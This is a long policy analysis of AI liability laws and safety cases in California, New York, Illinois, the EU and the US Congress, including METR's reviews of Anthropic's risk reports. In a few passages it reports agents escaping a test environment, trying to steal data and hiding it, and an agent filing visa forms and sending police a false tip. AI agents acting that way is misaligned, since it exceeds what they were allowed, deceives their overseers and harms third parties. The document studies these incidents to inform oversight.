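The amendments moved the trigger for penalties towards outcomes and the standard for judging developers towards effort because they responded to different complaints. Some critics feared that officials would punish companies over hypothetical dangers, so Wiener made harm or imminent risk a condition of the penalty. Others feared that companies would have to vouch for models that nobody can fully predict, so he required companies only to take care. Both changes protected developers. The harm condition gave the state one more thing to prove, as in a negligence suit, and did not turn the bill into an outcome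 test.

The civil penalty would also have been small compared with the harm. The final text capped it at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30% for later ones. Take a model that used $200 million of computing power and, because its developer was careless, had a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected penalty would be at most

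0.02 × 0.10 × $200 million = $400,000

a year. A developer would not buy an expensive safeguard to avoid that. The state could also have sought damages, however, and victims could have sued under ordinary tort law, so the penalty was only part of the incentive.

Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, and a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was closer to a test of residual risk, although a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

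On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It approved of the bill's link between liability and the quality of a company's protocol. It also wrote that "incentivizing the right outcome seems more promising than prescribing rules", evidently seeing the amended standard as a way to reward good results. The standard does this only in part. A careless company has a reason to avoid catastrophes, because normally only a catastrophe would expose it to penalties. But once a company meets the standard of care, the bill gives it no further reason to reduce the risk.

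Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. Legislators had already changed the bill's standard from assurance to care, which shifted it from judging the model to judging the developer. They had made this change openly, and their supporters had explained it.

### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill that drew on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The bill became law that autumn.

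SB 53 applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and respond to incidents. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

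SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safety of a model or the quality of a developer's safety framework. It prohibits a developer from misleading the public about its models' risks, but a false statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to those that actually cause harm. As with SB 1047, actual harm became part of the trigger, but under SB 53 an incident triggers only a duty to report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

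In its second letter on SB 1047, Anthropic warned that if companies only had to be open about their plans, they could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted harder incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. Even so, it later supported SB 53, which penalises a developer that breaks its own framework but adds no new liability for the catastrophe itself.

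New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

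The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, and Article 99 covers most other violations.

| Law | What opens a case | What settles it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a departure from the framework | Whether the developer met its duties and followed its own framework | $1 million per violation |
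| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A similar failure to publish, report or follow the framework | Whether the developer met its duties and followed its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | A suspected breach of the duties for general-purpose models, or a refusal to cooperate | Whether the provider broke the duty intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
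| EU AI Act, Article 99, banned practices | A suspected use of a banned practice, such as certain kinds of manipulation | Whether the practice meets the Act's definition | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher for large companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 99, other listed duties | A suspected breach of, for example, the rules for high-risk systems | Whether the company met the duty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for large companies |

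Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that the law will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

### A catastrophe without a violation

SB 53 works much like the own-framework law in the power-grid example. Suppose a model helps someone make a pathogen that kills 60 people. If the developer followed its framework, described its precautions honestly and reported the deaths on time, it owes no penalty. If it reported the deaths late, it can owe up to $1 million for the delay. A developer whose model has never hurt anyone can owe the same amount for skipping a test it promised in its framework.

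A catastrophe alone would not breach New York's law either, because its amended duties also concern publishing, reporting and following a framework. The same should be true in Illinois, whose law resembles the other two. In all three states, victims could still sue the developer for negligence or a defective product.

The EU's rules come somewhat closer to judging results. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so the European Commission can object that a provider's safeguards were too weak even if the provider did everything it had promised. An incident that killed sixty people would be strong evidence that the safeguards were too weak. But the Commission can impose a fine under Article 101 only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

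One of the bans in Article 5 of the Act depends even more on results. It forbids companies from using subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause them, or are reasonably likely to cause them, significant harm. The ban applies if distortion is either the aim or the effect, so a company can violate it without intending to distort anyone's decisions. But the ban doesn't cover harm caused without such a technique.

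A large penalty for inadequate effort can still deter more than a small penalty for bad results. For a developer with €50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### The range of proposals in 2026

State and federal legislators, companies and campaigners proposed very different rules in 2026. Some would protect nearly every developer that publishes a plan, while others would apply regardless of what precautions a developer took.

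| Proposal | Question that settles the case | Type of test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Did the developer publish its documents and avoid intentional or reckless harm? | Effort | Back in committee in May 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Did the developer lack reasonable safeguards against hacking that it should have foreseen? | Effort | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
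| Senate negotiators' draft | Did the developer design its products to prevent catastrophic risks? Is the model unsafe to release? | Effort, plus a judgment of risk | No published text by mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's federal draft | Does the model pose a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage? | Risk before release | Under revision in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Did the developer's AI cause the harm? | Outcome | Draft of October 2026 |
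| Future of Life Institute model bill | Did a frontier model cause catastrophic harm? | Outcome | Model text of July 2026 |

### The Illinois safe harbour

SB 3444 has roughly the form of the safe harbour in the power-grid example. It would protect a developer that published its safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover even disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

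A standard of intent or recklessness demands less of developers than negligence does. A developer that carelessly overlooks an obvious danger has failed to take reasonable care, but it has not necessarily been reckless, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Such companies are often liable whatever their state of mind.

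OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI also told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, and in June it published a blueprint for one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

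Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and to report incidents. According to Munis, it would also have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, physical injury or severe emotional distress. That clause appears to be an outcome test, and it covers chatbot cases like those in San Francisco more directly than the rest of the bill covers catastrophes.

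### Bills that ignore the developer's care

The clearest outcome test comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also drafted the product liability bill described earlier. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes to treat frontier AI development like blasting or storing explosives, but only if a model causes catastrophic harm. The developer would then be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

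The institute gives three reasons for ignoring care:

- The activity remains dangerous even with safeguards.

- Victims cannot see the design and training decisions that they would have to criticise in court.

- Developers can use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model.

The second reason does not strictly require an outcome test, because legislators could instead require developers to prove they had been careful, as under Colson's attenuated obligation of result. But that would help victims only when the developer's records were poor or its precautions inadequate.

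Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, a significant disruption of critical infrastructure or at least $1 billion in property damage. The law would count harm from a single event or over any 12 months. A model that caused nine deaths a month would therefore reach the threshold within a year, even if no single incident looked like a catastrophe. A model that caused 99 deaths in a year and no other qualifying harm would stay under the ordinary rules. Whether the developer's precautions mattered could then depend on a dispute over whether the model caused one more death.

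The rule for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, keeps one element of negligence. For five years after release, the developer would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from modified versions. A court would have to consider whether the developer could have predicted the harm, but not what it did to prevent it.

The bill would let victims sue and state attorneys general seek civil penalties. Like the institute's product liability bill, it would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto customers and bar the defence that the model acted on its own. But the institute's list of provisions does not include compulsory insurance, so the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described would remain for a developer whose model could cause more damage than the company is worth.

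Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written on AI liability, worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on bills that would increase developers' liability. Rhode Island's S 358, which Senator Victoria Gu introduced in 2025, would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. The bill would apply where the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human had done it.

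An AI agent that a hospital uses to free up storage space might delete a neighbouring clinic's records, causing a patient there to receive the wrong drug. A careful technician would have checked whose records they were, so the model's conduct falls below a human standard. Under the Rhode Island bill, the developer would have to pay even if it had tested the agent thoroughly and was not negligent. The court would still apply a standard of care, but to the model's behaviour rather than the company's. Ramakrishnan would instead let a jury infer the developer's negligence from similar facts.

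Such bills have had little success in the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals won little support. More modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

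### Federal bills based on a duty of care

The week before a Senate hearing, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the planned bill as imposing liability for reckless design. At the hearing, Hawley said that if a recklessly made product shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's systems, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

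*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, gives more detail and a somewhat lower threshold. The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to set up reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage. A case against a developer would therefore start with damage, but the outcome would depend on the developer's safeguards and what it knew or should have known.

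Press reports disagree on whether the bill had been introduced by early October. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) says the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) says they had already done so.

LaCasse reports that at the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended going further by making developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injuries or deaths linked to an AI cyber incident. He would also let people sue under the hacking law when an agent's attack causes them losses.

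Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more ambitious bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could presumably satisfy that duty and still cause a catastrophe. But the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

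Two earlier discussion drafts also relied on conduct. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, which would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that developers who fail to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions. Trahan supported an effort test in June and an outcome test in October. The two tests can work together, because a regulator can check a developer's plans before an incident and victims can claim compensation afterwards.

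### Anthropic's change of emphasis

In 2024, Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm occurs, but its second letter added that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In June 2026, it proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposed penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

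The framework also rejected the idea behind SB 3444. Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with federal rules should not in itself give a company immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law, so a developer could pass every federal check and still lose a lawsuit.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence.

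Blocking a release because of the model's risk is closer to an outcome test than anything in Anthropic's 2024 letters, but somebody has to estimate that risk. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate, so an evaluator might end up judging the developer's tests and safeguards instead.

Safety advocates criticised the draft for other reasons. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with mandatory risk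 assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### The administration's reliance on liability

The Trump administration preferred lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". He also said that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

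Events soon tested this policy. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 葉, the agents tried to steal data and hide what they had done. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Anthropic told the governments concerned months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs.

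The White House then told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and to help repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of them. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just created, warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". This was mainly an effort test, because an incident would draw the task force's attention but the task force would object to how the company responded.

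The task force has no statutory powers, so it could not penalise anyone on its own authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It planned a system for companies to report incidents and commissioned a study of AI risks, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The safety accord that AI executives had signed in September was, in Trump's words, only "morally binding".

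Relying on liability therefore meant relying on existing law, which has gaps. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an AI agent acts on its own. It may also be unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent is to blame. Stanciuc reports that Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable.

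The administration had other ways to control developers. In June it had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The controls took effect before any court had found the company liable.

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability after the October incidents, but warns that it might not work, could restrict open models and might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. Strict liability would have made little difference to the incidents Anthropic disclosed, because nobody appears to have suffered a loss they could sue over. The agent left parts of the visa forms blank, so officials never processed them, and the police flagged the tip as spam. A regulator that wants to treat incidents like these as warnings and act on them has to examine what the developer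 did to contain its agents, even if it would judge a later disaster entirely by the result.

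## Safety cases: from a claim about risk to a review of measures

Most of the laws described so far apply after something has gone wrong or a company has failed to publish a document. A safety case requires the developer to argue in advance that its model is safe. Industries in which a failure can kill have long relied on such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used them for decades, and AI companies have begun to adopt the method. A safety case's main claim is about residual risk, so in principle it is an outcome test. Whether it remains one in practice depends on the evidence for that claim and on who can reject the case.

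### Following one claim down to its evidence

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with extensive biology knowledge. The top claim in the developer's safety case is that the release will raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by no more than 1 in 10,000. Three sub-claims support this claim. The figures are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for such an attack | Judgement of counter-terrorism specialists |
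| Unrestricted help from the model would raise each person's chance of success by 1 percentage point | Laboratory trials with novices, plus expert guesses about steps that no trial can include |
| The safeguards defeat all but 1 in 2,000 of these people | 300 attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards, all unsuccessful |

Multiplying the three figures gives the expected number of extra attacks per year, which at this size is practically the same as the chance of one:

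20 × 0.01 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000

The top claim therefore follows from the sub-claims, but the evidence for the third is far too weak. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 100 would succeed. With that figure, the sum becomes

20 × 0.01 × 1/100 = 1/500

which is twenty times the risk in the top claim. To support 1 in 2,000, the testers would need about 6,000 failed attempts, and they would have to be as skilled and patient as real attackers.

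At this point the developer usually drops the numerical claim and writes instead that outside experts tried 300 times to defeat the safeguards and failed, that a filter screens every conversation, and that staff ban suspicious accounts. A reviewer can check each of these statements, but all of them would still be true if the real risk were 1 in 500. The top claim is still about risk, but the reviewer has verified only that the developer ran tests and installed safeguards.

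Someone then has to accept or reject the case. The operator of a British offshore platform may not operate it until a regulator accepts the case. At an AI company, the reviewer and the decision maker may both be colleagues of the people who wrote the case. Whoever judges the case also needs a standard for accepting it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so somebody must still decide which risks are acceptable.

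### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has had an answer to that question since the 1940s. A miner named Edwards died when the side of an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much, but in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found it liable. Asquith, one of the judges, explained that, before any accident, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between the two.

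This is stricter than Hand's formula, under which an owner may decline any precaution that costs more than it saves. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a firm might have to spend up to three times the expected benefit to protect workers, and between two and ten times to protect the public, depending on the level of risk. In the power-grid example, the second filter cost $15 million and averted an expected loss of $10 million, so under Hand's formula a developer could decline it without being negligent. Even at a factor of two, the developer would have to spend up to $20 million, so it would have to buy the filter.

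The Executive also sets upper limits on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, ten times the limit for the public. For a single industrial site, it proposed treating a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable. The 1 in 500 risk that the evidence supports for the biology model would exceed that limit, although the 1 in 10,000 that its developer claims would be within it.

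The British rule therefore combines an outcome test with an effort test. Above the limit, a firm normally has to reduce the risk or stop, however much it has spent on safety. Below it, the effort test of gross disproportion applies. The effort test decides most cases because most British industries keep risks well below the limits. Inspectors seldom need a calculation, since they usually check first whether the firm follows recognised good practice. An inspector of AI developers would have little settled practice to check against.

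The burden of proof brings the rule closer to an outcome test. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case brought after a dumper truck driver died under a load of soil, the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only prove that the employer did not achieve the required result, a safe workplace. The employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This resembles what Colson calls an attenuated obligation of result. The European Commission thought the British rule was too lenient and argued before the European Court of Justice that employers should be responsible for workers' safety regardless of what was practicable, but it lost in 2007.

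### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay containing a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. It was completed the year before the fire and should have identified this danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

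BAE Systems, the aircraft's design authority, wrote most of the safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and a project team at the ministry had to approve the work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had given the ministry the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it, and the project team approved it.

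All three assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Part of their mistake was judging the design by its results. They took a long record without such a fire as proof that the design was sound, and used it as an excuse not to examine the design.

The Nimrod safety case failed badly despite having an independent adviser, but we can't tell from one disaster how often this happens. Haddon-Cave thought a competent case would probably have caught the danger, and he wanted to keep the method. He recommended making the documents shorter, writing them in-house, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming that the system was safe.

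### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence for that conclusion and overlook the evidence against it, so engineers looking for hazards should instead ask how the system could kill someone. She also objects that companies often write the safety case after settling the design, when changes are expensive, and that supporters had produced very little evidence that safety cases work.

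As an alternative, Leveson points to SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. It prescribes what builders must do to keep water out of the hull and requires objective evidence, such as test records for particular parts, that they have done it. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century, but it has lost none certified under SUBSAFE. SUBSAFE is an effort test, and its results appear excellent, but nobody can compare the fleet with a similar one that lacked the programme, and submarines improved in other ways over the same period.

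Practitioners had already conceded much of this. In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), Tim Kelly, a leading developer of the notation that many engineers use for safety cases, described several kinds of bad case, including one in which the authors make excuses for a design they can no longer change and another that nobody consults once it is written. He wanted to improve safety cases rather than reduce their number. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) addresses bias by asking authors to search for "defeaters", or reasons their argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one.

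Rushby also favours safety cases for a more basic reason. Rulebooks also rely on an argument that systems built to their rules will be safe, but they usually leave it unstated. The Navy could write good rules for submarines because engineers understood how hulls and pipes fail. AI developers lack that kind of knowledge, as Anthropic argued in 2024 when it opposed prescriptive rules, so it is better to write the argument down so that critics can attack it.

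Nobody has established whether safety cases reduce accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of safety cases and collected evidence for and against each, but such a survey cannot measure an effect on accidents. Britain required safety cases for offshore platforms from 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. It also transferred offshore safety to a different regulator and changed many other rules, so comparing accident rates before and after would not isolate the effect of safety cases. Major accidents are also so rare that any comparison would need decades of data.

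### The AI Security Institute's templates

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has helped to develop sample safety cases that AI companies can adapt. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, sets out how a developer can argue that a model is not capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer lists the ways attackers might use the model, derives test tasks from them and shows that the model fails those tasks. This is evidence about the model rather than the company's diligence, but the model's failure proves little unless the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities, so a reviewer still has to judge their effort.

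*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that do have dangerous abilities. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts that effort into an estimate of how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter. More of the argument is quantitative than in most safety cases, but it still needs assumptions about how many attackers there are and how persistent they would be.

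How confident should a reader be in such a case? Doubts add up quickly. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all of them hold is only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. They found this difficult, although trying could help improve the case. They propose, among other things, having several language models estimate the certainty of each claim, compare their reasons and revise their estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

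The institute is not a regulator and does not license models, so it cannot stop a release by rejecting a case. The sample cases also concern hypothetical models, so there was no real case to accept or reject.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nearest thing to a complete public safety case for real models is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was written as practice. It assesses misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer did not intend. The report puts the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe in this way at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) was more critical of a later report on Claude Opus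 4.6. It objected to the strength of the reasoning and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

Anthropic's safety policy now requires such reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to mid-July and rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report. Its argument consists of eight claims, including that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" and that, if it did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

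These are claims about risk, but they are too vague to add up. Suppose that "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is

0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%

If "very unlikely" means 10%, it is 4%. A reader could reasonably accept either meaning, but might consider only the first result low.

Much of the support for the claim about risk describes measures Anthropic takes, such as monitoring its staff's use of the models, confining models during training and reviewing changes to its code. Anthropic also cites evidence about the models themselves, including its alignment assessment and its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

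In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's assessors Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

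This counts against a simple version of the drift from judging results to judging effort. The reviewers looked at a long list of precautions but based their conclusion on what the models could not do. That argument holds only until the models improve. A safety case for a much more capable model would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing. Reviewers would then have to say they could not tell whether the risk was low, or accept the precautions as a substitute for evidence that it was.

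METR also had no power to reject the report, and a negative verdict would not have stopped Anthropic from using or selling its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent its public mission, can request an external review but had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

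METR came closer to a rejection in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can thus accept the top claim while doubting a more specific one that the developer's policy relies on.

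For that review METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis. But Anthropic could still remove confidential information. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

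Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to check safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. On this view, accepting or rejecting a case means little until there are shared standards for judging it.

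### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. These are all things a developer does, so a developer could follow every guideline without showing how much risk remained.

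OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters each new stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

OpenAI judges that evidence itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it adopted in 2025, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which the leadership can approve or reject. A model with highly dangerous capabilities may be released only once its risks are "sufficiently minimized". The leadership decides what is sufficient,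 and the phrase gives no number for the residual risk it appears to limit. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting these rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

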